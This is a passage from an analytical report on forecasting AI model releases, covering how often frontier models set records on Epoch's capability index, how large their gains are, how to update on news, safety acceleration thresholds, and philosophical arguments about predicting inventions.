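The regular spacing of records comes mostly from one company's development cycle. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records up to June 2026. Of the 15 gaps through November, eight ended when the record holder beat its own model (OpenAI in seven cases). Those eight average 61 days, with a coefficient of variation of 0.34. The seven gaps that ended with a change of company average 43 days, with a coefficient of 0.80, close to the 1 expected of a Poisson process. If the lead keeps passing between companies, as it did in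 the autumn, the even spacing of earlier records is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

A company's own schedule can still inform an estimate for the next month. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35 over the same periods, while Google's widened in 2026. Segreto warns against extending the trend because part of the fall came from a switch to smaller, more frequent updates, and a company can make that switch only once.

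The gaps between past releases of the largest models are evidence against a major release in December. The top models in OpenAI's main line since GPT-5.2 came out 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days apart. The coming month covers days 17 to 47 after the latest of these, and only one of the six gaps ended in that range. Anthropic's Fable models came out 84 and 69 days apart, and 3 January is only 55 days after Fable 5.2. However, Anthropic could take the record with an Opus model instead, and Google has its own schedule.

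Companies may also time releases in response to rivals. Four times since September 2024, another company has taken the record from OpenAI, and each time OpenAI released a new top model within 30 days (after 16, 23, 30 and 8 days). Given how often OpenAI releases models, this would happen by chance about 7% of the time. In the two earlier cases, both in 2024, OpenAI took 40 and 84 days to set a new record. The pattern suggests that OpenAI responds to rivals, but four cases are too few to be sure.

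A rival's release can change the launch date of a finished model much faster than it can lead to a new one, so if a company responds with a release within days, that model must already have been nearly ready. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies that see their competitors' benchmark scores and adjust their spending each month. It spreads each change over three months to reflect the delay between a decision and its effect. The simulation assumes that companies react to one another, so it isn't evidence that real companies do, but the delay is a sensible feature.

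If reactions are common, a self-exciting process describes releases better than a Poisson process does. In a self-exciting process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. The simplest version sets the rate at time t to

rate(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier events. Each event adds α to the rate, and β controls how quickly that addition fades. On average an event triggers α/β others. If that number were 0.3, about 30% of all releases would be reactions to earlier ones. Such a process produces gaps with a coefficient of variation above 1, so it is a poor fit for records, whose coefficient is about 0.5. It could still fit releases as a whole.

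Commercial dates are easy to suggest as a cause of a release's timing, but hard to test. Hindustan Times noted that Fable 5.2 was released shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, but a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to release a strong model whenever it has one.

The effect of the end-of-year holidays is clearer. In each of the last three winters, Epoch AI's table has no new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google between 18 December and 20 January. (The table includes only models that Epoch scored, so it may miss minor ones.) If the pattern holds, the month from 4 December has only two weeks in which a record is likely. But companies also tend to release models just before the break. OpenAI set records with o1 on 17 December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, though nobody set one in December 2023. The holidays therefore don't clearly lower the chance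 for the whole month. But if no record has been set by 18 December, the pattern suggests that a forecaster should sharply cut the estimate for the remaining days, even though the time since the last record would otherwise suggest raising it.

### Updating on news

News about a coming release can move the estimate much further than elapsed time. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

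The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a sign appears when a release follows as when none does.

If a certain kind of leak is four times as common before a record release as otherwise, seeing one would raise the 42% chance in the September table to 74%. The prior odds are 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72, and multiplying them by four gives odds of about 2.9, which is a 74% probability.

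Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 months, 42 have a record and 58 don't. If a leak appears in 60% of the months with a record and 15% of those without, it appears in about 25 of the 42 and 9 of the 58. About three-quarters of the months with a leak therefore have a record. Of the months without a leak, about 17 have a record and 49 don't, so the absence of a leak lowers the chance of a record to 25%.

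Nobody has measured these ratios for AI releases, so the ratio of four in this example is only an illustration. But past launches show which signs deserve a high ratio.

An announced launch date is strong evidence of a release but weaker evidence of a record, and how much weaker depends on the company. In the first eight months of 2026, OpenAI launched four new top models (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6), and three of them set records. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and only Fable 5 set a record. An OpenAI launch date was therefore much stronger evidence of a record than an Anthropic one, although Anthropic's two records in the autumn have narrowed the difference.

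A limited preview is a good sign of an upcoming general release if the company plans to open the model to everyone. Google's preview of Gemini 4 Carbon came about two weeks before the general release. But some models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, stay restricted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A forecaster who treated every restricted model as an upcoming public release would overestimate the chance of a release.

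The one recent test suggests caution about lowering the estimate a lot when a company declares a pause. After OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. That was the second-longest of the six recent gaps in OpenAI's main line, so the slowdown may have had some effect, but 75 days is not long. A pause in training doesn't stop a company from releasing models it has already trained, so a forecaster needs to know which stage of the work has stopped.

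Vague promises carry almost no information about when a release will come. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company will make its models nicer to work with in "upcoming releases". Altman gave no date, and the head of an AI company could say the same in any month, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

Signs also have to be independent before their ratios can be multiplied. One sign with a ratio of four raises 42% to 74%, and a second, unrelated sign with the same ratio raises it to 92%. Five news sites repeating the same leak count as one sign, so the estimate should stay at 74%.

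## What counts as a major capability jump, and how often one happens

A 45% chance of a record release covers records of any size. GPT-5 Pro beat the previous best ECI score by 0.29 points and o1-mini beat it by 6.64, yet each counts once in the base rate. Estimating the chance of a major jump in the next month therefore also requires a rule for how large a jump must be to count as major. People use at least three such rules, which often give different results for the same model.

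### Three meanings of a jump

The simplest rule looks at the gain over the previous record. If C(n) is the score of the nth record, the gain is

G = C(n) − C(n−1)

and the release is a jump if G reaches a threshold fixed in advance, such as 3 points.

Another rule compares the new score with the trend. A straight line through the records has a level a and a slope b, and the distance of a model with score C from that line at time t is

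R = C − (a + bt)

The release is a jump if R is larger than the usual scatter of records around the line. A record set after a long wait can be a large gain over the previous one and still sit on the trend, because the line kept rising in the meantime.

A trend break is a lasting change in the line itself. From some date T onwards, the frontier follows

a + bt + d + s(t − T)

where d is a one-off step and s is a change in slope. A break has happened if d or s differs from zero and later releases stay on the new line, so no single release can establish one.

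The threshold for a major capability jump can apply to either G or R. The next table lists both for the 13 records in Epoch AI's September table, with R measured from the line Epoch AI fits through those records.

| Record release | Gain over previous record | Width of the score's 90% range | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 6.64 | 5.05 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 6.03 | 2.80 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.96 | 4.67 | −0.4 |
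| o3 | 2.43 | 3.17 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 0.45 | 5.33 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | fixed | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.29 | 3.59 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.77 | 3.77 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.01 | 4.20 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.15 | 5.95 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2.33 | 5.14 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 5.93 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 6.43 | +0.5 |

The two measures can give different results. Gemini 3 Pro had the fourth-largest gain in the table but was a point below the trend, because the record it beat had fallen even further below it.

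### How often large gains occur

With the same 24-month window and Poisson formula as before, the counts give these chances:

| Gain of at least | Records | Within a month | 90% range | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 13 | 42% | 29–57% | over 99% |
| 2 points | 8 | 28% | 17–44% | 98% |
| 3 points | 3 | 12% | 4–25% | 78% |
| 5 points | 2 | 8% | 2–21% | 63% |

The monthly chance depends more on the threshold than on anything else in the calculation. Four of the eight gains above 2 points are below 2.5, so raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 cuts the monthly chance from 28% to 15%. The data show no natural boundary in that range. But no gains fall between 3.16 and 6.03 points, so any threshold between those values gives the same monthly chance.

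The 8% chance of a large gain is based on o1-mini and o1, which came out 96 days apart and used the same new technique. The Poisson model treats them as independent events, but counting them as one halves the chance to 4%. The choice of window also raises the estimates, because the window starts with the largest gain in the data. None of the four records between GPT-4 and o1-mini gained more than 1.2 points. Starting the count in April 2023 lowers the monthly chance of a 3-point gain from 12% to 7%.

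Measurement error in the scores also makes these counts uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.16 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, but the 90% range of each score is more than 5 points wide. If the two errors were independent, the 90% range for the gain would run from about −0.8 to 7.1 points. The true range is probably narrower, because both models were scored on many of the same tests and some errors cancel. Even so, it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 Pro cleared a 3-point threshold.

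Later editions of the index have already changed some of these gains. In late November, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about that model, gave it 155 points, up from 153.31 in September. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153 and GPT-5 Pro rose to 151, so Gemini 3 Pro's gain shrank from 2.77 points to about 2. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro grew from a quarter of a point to about 2. A bet on a jump needs a named edition even more than a bet on a record does, because a gain depends on two scores and both can change.

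### The gain in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 probably made the largest gain since o1. Its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is the difference between two rounded scores, so the gain lies somewhere between 4 and 6 points. Another index agrees that the step was large. On the figures from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 has 65 points and Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on general sale until then, has 59. (The two indices use different units, so 6 points on one can't be compared with 5 on the other.)

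Including the autumn, there were four gains of 3 points or more in 27 months, which gives a 14% chance per month. For gains of 5 points or more, the chance is 10% if Fable 5.2 qualifies and 7% if it doesn't. For gains of 2 points or more, it is 28% or 31%, depending on how Astra's gain of about 2 points over Fable 5.1 rounds.

Assessments of how large the step was differ. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called the model "moderately more capable" than its predecessor. He reviewed Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser restrictions. In one exercise, graders estimated that the biology work teams did with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Zvi still described the results as a modest improvement all round. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos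 5.2* (2026) is more enthusiastic in tone and reports, among other things, that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That result can't be used in a base rate because there is no earlier series to compare it with.

### What the trend allows

Epoch publishes a 90% prediction interval around its trend, the range in which the score of the next record should fall with 90% probability if the trend holds. The calculation has three steps:

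1. Epoch resamples the benchmark data at random 500 times and recalculates every model's score each time. This shows how far the scores could have differed by luck.
2. It fits a straight line to the records in each of the 500 versions. Each line has its own slope and its own scatter, and the scatter gives a spread of plausible scores around the line on any date.
3. It averages the 500 spreads and cuts off the lowest and highest 5%.

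On 9 June 2026 the line is at 161.95 and the interval runs from 158.91 to 166.90. The records scatter around the line by about 1.2 points, which alone would give an interval of roughly 2 points on either side. The rest of the width comes from uncertainty about the scores, and therefore about the line. The interval describes how good the next record would be if one came out on a given day, but not the chance that one will.

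All 13 records fall inside the interval around Epoch's trend line. This doesn't test the trend, because Epoch fitted the line to those same records. A fairer test would compare a release with a line fitted only to earlier models. We can come close to that test with o1, because Epoch fits a separate line to non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On 17 December 2024, the top of the interval around that line was about 139.2. o1 scored 142.67, about 3.5 points higher.

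o1's score is ordinary against the line for reasoning models, 1.6 points above the middle of an interval that ran from 137.6 to 144.2 that day. But that line exists only because o1 and its successors turned out to follow it. In December 2024 a forecaster had only two reasoning models and could not have known whether they were outliers or the start of a new trend. o1-mini has the largest gain in the data, yet when it came out in September 2024 it was inside the non-reasoning interval, which reached 137.7 that day. The record it beat was nearly three months old and a point below the non-reasoning line, so much of the gain was catching up to the trend.

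GPT-6 Astra followed the trend. Lee's score of 166 was close to the trend line's value of 165.3 on 3 September 2026 and within the interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to classify. Its score of 174 is just above 173.9, the top of the interval on 9 November. But Epoch built the interval from the September scores, and Astra's score has since risen from 166 to 169. If the same change added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, it would be about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. The late-November page also gives the best score as 173. A forecaster would need to refit the trend line to the new scores before calling Fable 5.2 a jump above the trend.

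The same adjustment gives a rough threshold for a major jump in the coming month. The top of the interval rises from about 175 on 4 December to 176.5 on 3 January, and adding 3 points makes that 178 to 179.5. The record is 173 or 174, so a new model would have to beat it by around 5 points to exceed the adjusted range. Gains of that size have occurred in about 7% to 10% of months.

### One test can double while the index barely moves

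Astra's launch looked like a much bigger event on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve every game, that the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that Astra then scored 62.7% under the standard interface, more than twice the previous best.

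Much of this follows from the S-shaped curve that links the index to benchmark scores. Astra is about 4 points above Opus 5 on the ECI. With a slope of 0.34, the curve turns those 4 points into a rise from 30% to 63%, and the next 4 points would add only 24 percentage points more. The same curve would have given Claude Opus 4.6 about 4% in March, but it scored 0.5%, so progress on ARC-AGI-3 was somewhat faster than on the index even after allowing for the curve.

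Using a different harness, the program that feeds the games to the model and manages what it remembers, raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points to 99.9%. That was more than the 32.5 points gained by switching from Opus 5 to Astra. A forecaster who sets a jump threshold on a single benchmark therefore has to specify the harness too.

Astra improved less on other tests. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, but the accuracy score doesn't measure speed.

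One measure does suggest a departure from trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model answers without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), and expresses the result as a time horizon like METR's. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics problems alone. That is about three years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturates the test, and anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible, but even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

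Astra was on trend by the index, twice as good as its best predecessor on one benchmark, and years ahead on another measure. With dozens of benchmarks in use, at least one will show a jump after almost any strong release. The chance of a jump on at least one measure is therefore far higher than the chances in the table above, so forecasters should choose their measure before the month begins.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

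Researchers argued about whether such leaps are real well before ARC-AGI-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is arithmetic, where GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero as the model grew and then rose abruptly. If abilities arrive this way, smooth trends are a poor guide to what the next model can do.

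Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the leap. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and counts only if every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently, gets the whole answer right with probability

p^10

If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with independent probability p, it gets all ten right 11% of the time at p = 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. An all-or-nothing score can therefore rise sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that the curves for arithmetic tasks became smooth when answers received partial credit. It also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two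 scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. It deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image models by using a harsh enough metric.

This explained many of the examples, but later work found exceptions. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and found tasks on which performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. The pattern remained when they used smooth metrics. Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that some leaps can still be predicted. Training a small model a little on the task makes the ability appear earlier, and researchers can use the shift in the threshold to make forecasts for larger models, in some cases models with up to four times the training compute.

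A jump produced by the scoring method can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit number can't use one with only nine correct digits, so for them the rise from 11% to 60% is the real improvement. The dispute is mainly relevant to whether anyone could have predicted the jump. If the score depends on a quantity that changes smoothly, a forecaster can track that quantity and work out when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply.

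### Testing for a trend break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress has changed across frontier models. It used four measures: the ECI, the METR time horizon, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves: a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a bend at a date estimated from the data, and five curves that speed up by different amounts, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early releases, measured the error on the releases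 of the following six months, then added one more release to the early group and repeated the process. It also removed observations to check whether the choice of best curve depended on just a few of them.

Progress clearly sped up on three of the four measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off step and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish which growth law is right. The pair of lines also had an advantage that forecasters lack in real time, because someone sorted the models into the two groups after seeing how they turned out.

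WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the work companies have recently trained them for. But this series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training on such checks works well. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

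When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the September line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other, and it then rose about 8 points a year faster. In the formula for a trend break, d is 4.7 and s is about 8.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024, but in METR's series it found a 40% speed-up starting only in October. The April date may come from the method, which fits a line that can bend but not jump. Such a line has to start rising earlier to reach the scores that reasoning models got in the autumn. Even in hindsight, the two dates for the break are half a year apart.

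One break in the 42 months since March 2023 suggests a chance of about 2% a month, with a 90% range of 0.4% to 9%. But a bet on this could not be settled in January, because a doubling of the slope on 4 December would put the new line only 1.2 points above the old one a month later, which is the size of the usual scatter.

### More records can mean less progress

The speed of the frontier depends on how often records fall and on how large they are:

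points per month = records per month × average gain per record

For the whole 24-month window, this is 0.54 × 2.50, or 1.35 points a month. The two halves of the window look quite different:

| Period | Records | Average gain | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 6 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | 7 | 1.78 | 1.04 |

The second year had more records than the first but about 38% less progress. Some of the difference comes from the step with o1-mini and o1, which fell in the first year, and some from the quiet summer of 2026. A straight line still fits the records well, so the table isn't evidence that the trend is slowing. But it does show that more frequent releases don't imply faster progress, as people often assume.

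Companies can set more records without making more progress by splitting the same improvement across several releases. This makes a record in a given month more likely and a large gain less likely. To account for this in its April study, Epoch also ran the tests on daily values, with the frontier rising evenly between records, and the main conclusions held.

The size of a jump also depends on which model counts as the predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than OpenAI's previous model on the Artificial Analysis index, but it didn't advance the frontier there because Fable 5.2 already scored higher.

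### Jumps in other technologies

Two years of AI records are a narrow basis for judging rare events, so some researchers have looked at the history of other technologies. The research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for discontinuities, as Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The group measured each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. In the notation used above,

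size in years = R / b

It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per kilogram, and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any earlier ship.

By this measure, reasoning models were a small jump. o1 was 8.4 points above the middle of the trend line for non-reasoning models, which rose by 6.4 points a year, so it was about 1.3 years ahead of the trend. Ten years of progress at that rate would have been 64 points, more than the gap between LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, and Claude Fable 5.

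The study shows that very large discontinuities do happen, but it doesn't give a monthly chance of one. The group often picked a trend because someone had suggested that it contained a jump, so ten events in 37 trends is more than a random sample would yield. Many of the trends also moved so slowly before the event that a modest improvement could equal a century of usual progress. AI moves so fast that an improvement equal to a century of its usual progress would have to be extremely large.

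### A formal threshold for acceleration

Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards if AI begins to speed up AI research, but each defines the jump that would trigger them differently. OpenAI's definition refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, and Anthropic's to two years' worth of progress in one year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared definition, in which a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

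The two companies' rules are nearly equivalent, since both amount to twelve more months of progress than normal. Three months at five times the usual rate bring fifteen months of progress instead of three, and a year at twice the usual rate brings twenty-four instead of twelve.

To apply the rule, take a company's new best model n and an earlier best model from the same company, k releases back and at least three months older. The rate of improvement is

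r = (C(n) − C(n−k)) / (t(n) − t(n−k))

and the company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times a baseline rate r₀. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If it kept absorbing new releases, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the rate and never trigger anything.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. The model scored 161 points on Anthropic's own version of the index, whose scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 points 134 days earlier, so the rate of gain was 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is therefore 2.66, well below the threshold of five. At that baseline, reaching the threshold would take a gain of about 20 points in three months, which is three times the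 largest gain in the table of records.

Epoch's public scores give lower ratios. Claude Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.6 by 22 points a year, or 1.4 times Anthropic's baseline on the same scale. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5 at 1.3 to 1.8 times the baseline, depending on how much of the difference comes from the new edition of the index.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. o1 scored 13.6 points more than the GPT-4o of August 2024, which was 133 days older, a rate of 37 points a year. That is 5.8 times the non-reasoning trend of 6.4 points a year, enough to cross the threshold, but 2.3 times the 16.4 from the Mythos example. If the purpose is to catch AI that automates research, a crossing in 2024 would also have been a false alarm, because the rule measures the speed of progress and not its cause. Anterola and colleagues accept this and suggest checking for other causes, such as a sudden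 rise in computing power, though they add that faster progress might justify more caution whatever caused it. A company could also avoid the trigger by delaying a release, since the formula usually uses public release dates.

People now dispute the cause in Anthropic's case. METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, estimated in November that AI speeds up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Zvi argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic can't confidently claim that Mythos 5.2 stays below its threshold for automated research. METR's figure is for an unreleased model, though he considers the two models reasonably close. Faster research doesn't necessarily improve models by the same factor, because training also needs chips and time. Anthropic makes this distinction in its policy, and its threshold refers to the overall rate of progress, which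 has not yet doubled on Epoch's public scores.

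## Why nobody can name the next invention in advance

The base rates so far count record releases but don't account for what makes each new model better. The two largest gains in the series came from a new technique, training models to reason at length, which no forecaster could have found in a list of past records. Some philosophers argue that predicting an invention is logically impossible. If they are right, it is unclear how anyone can estimate the monthly probability of advances in AI.

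### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as the belief that history moves by necessity, according to fixed principles, towards a definite end. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was a leading example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the argument from Popper's preface, where it has five steps:

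1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the historicists' project fails.

Only the first three steps matter for forecasting AI. McDonough illustrates them with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation based on the population trends and limited resources of his day. Malthus couldn't account for later improvements in farming because nobody had made them yet.

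Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", as quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface. Suppose a scientist announces on Monday the full content of a discovery that a colleague will make on Tuesday. People then know it on Monday, so the colleague has nothing left to discover.

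Popper admitted that this wasn't a formal proof. He published a longer argument in *The Open Universe* (1982), which aims to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine predicting its own next answer has to do all the work that leads to that answer, so the prediction can't come before the answer. Popper concluded that a whole society can't scientifically predict its own future knowledge either.

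Popper applied the argument to other events only as far as new knowledge affects them, and he accepted that economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Astronomers can predict eclipses without such conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this possible only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and human societies are none of these.

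AI records fit that description only in part. They recur, and their rate was fairly steady for two years, but money, chips and legislation all affect them from outside. The ECI frontier's gain of 14 points a year is what Popper called a trend, not a law, and a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. The estimated 45% chance of a record in the coming month therefore assumes that the conditions of the past two years continue. Popper didn't object to using trends this way and accepted that observing them has practical value.

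Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1959, often couldn't tell who had held the theory Popper was attacking. In *Historical Laws* he called the claimed collapse of historicism premature. Popper was not arguing against forecasters who give a 45% chance of a major AI release or capability jump in a given month.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adapted Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) to criticise managers and social scientists who claim to predict human behaviour. He imagines two people in the Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because they have just invented it by describing it.

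MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it. A Stone Age forecaster who lacks the idea of a wheel could not get it from any amount of data about past inventions. Popper's version of the argument is about knowledge in general rather than concepts.

MacIntyre restricted the argument to radically new concepts, because people have predicted some inventions. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines four centuries before anyone flew one. He could do so because he already had the ideas of a machine and of flight, and only had to combine them.

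The restriction makes the argument easier to defend, but the argument then covers fewer cases. Many advances in AI come from combining or increasing things that researchers can already name, such as computing power, data quality and training time. A model can set a record using only ideas that an expert would have understood a year earlier.

MacIntyre said that nobody could have predicted the wheel, but he thought some things about discovery are predictable. Among the regularities people can rely on, he listed that putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem tends to get it solved sooner, which is a forecast about the rate of discovery.

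### What follows and what doesn't

Both versions support the conclusion that nobody can completely describe an invention that nobody has made yet. Anyone who could describe it completely would know everything needed to make it, and anyone who knows that already has the invention.

A forecast that leaves out some of K is a different matter:

| What the forecast states | Example | Is it possible in advance? |
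|---|---|---|
| A rate | About 45% of months bring a record release | Yes |
| A date | A better model will come out by March | Yes |
| A function | A model will solve a certain class of mathematics problems | Yes |
| An effect | Cheaper models will reduce what companies pay for programming | Yes |
| A rough approach | Training models to reason for longer will improve them | Yes, if the words for it already exist |
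| A complete method | The full training recipe of the next record holder | No, unless someone already has it |

"Possible" here means only that the forecast doesn't contradict itself. It may still be wrong, and we can't use logic to work out how often. Popper's argument doesn't apply to a bet on a record release, because that bet requires only a rate and a date.

### Objections to the two premises

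Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts for 2040 than against forecasts for next month. Its premise that knowledge influences events is hard to deny over a century but much weaker over a month, because a discovery made on 10 December has little time to affect a model released by 3 January. Most of what will decide whether the coming month has a record is already known to someone.

Not every event depends on new knowledge. A company could set the next record by training a larger model with methods it already uses. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay from a free-market economics institute, also points out that even if nobody can predict all the important developments in history, somebody might still predict one of them.

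The premise that nobody can predict new knowledge has drawn more criticism. Critics object that people often know what an invention will do before they know how it will work. Mises Wire gives the example of people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. A defender of Popper can reply that these people predicted only a use for the knowledge that engineers later gained. That reply is correct, but it concedes that people can predict an invention's use, which is what a forecaster needs. An investor in 1900, for example, would have gained a lot from knowing that television was coming.

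The essay prefers a different objection, arguing that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people don't have now, so his premise is true by definition and gives us no information about the world. It compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, since nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The students may still know every answer, and Popper's definition likewise doesn't show that the future holds any surprises.

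The essay grants that unexpected discoveries will probably continue, since history is full of them. But that is a generalisation from past cases, which is the same kind of evidence as a base rate. Anyone who relies on it has to accept that past discoveries are some evidence about future ones.

Popper's formal proof covers only a predictor's own results, which leaves open whether someone else could predict them. An outsider who knows a laboratory's budget, staff and past output might predict that it will make a discovery, even if the staff doubt it. But an outsider who could state the discovery in full would have made it first, so Popper thought the limit applied to society as a whole.

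The "we" in Popper's premise also doesn't distinguish between people who know different things. When a company has made an invention but not published it, its staff already know what the public has yet to learn. An employee could describe the invention completely, and a journalist with a good source could describe some of it. Outsiders don't know about a finished model because the company keeps it secret, and nothing in logic prevents them from finding out.

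### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to doubt it, because physicists at his laboratory had split atoms the year before by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

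Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his own account, he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street soon afterwards. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

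Szilard applied for patents on the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would work. He suspected beryllium. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the decisive evidence in uranium in December 1938, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained as the splitting of the nucleus, or fission. Enrico Fermi's team, which included Szilard, ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

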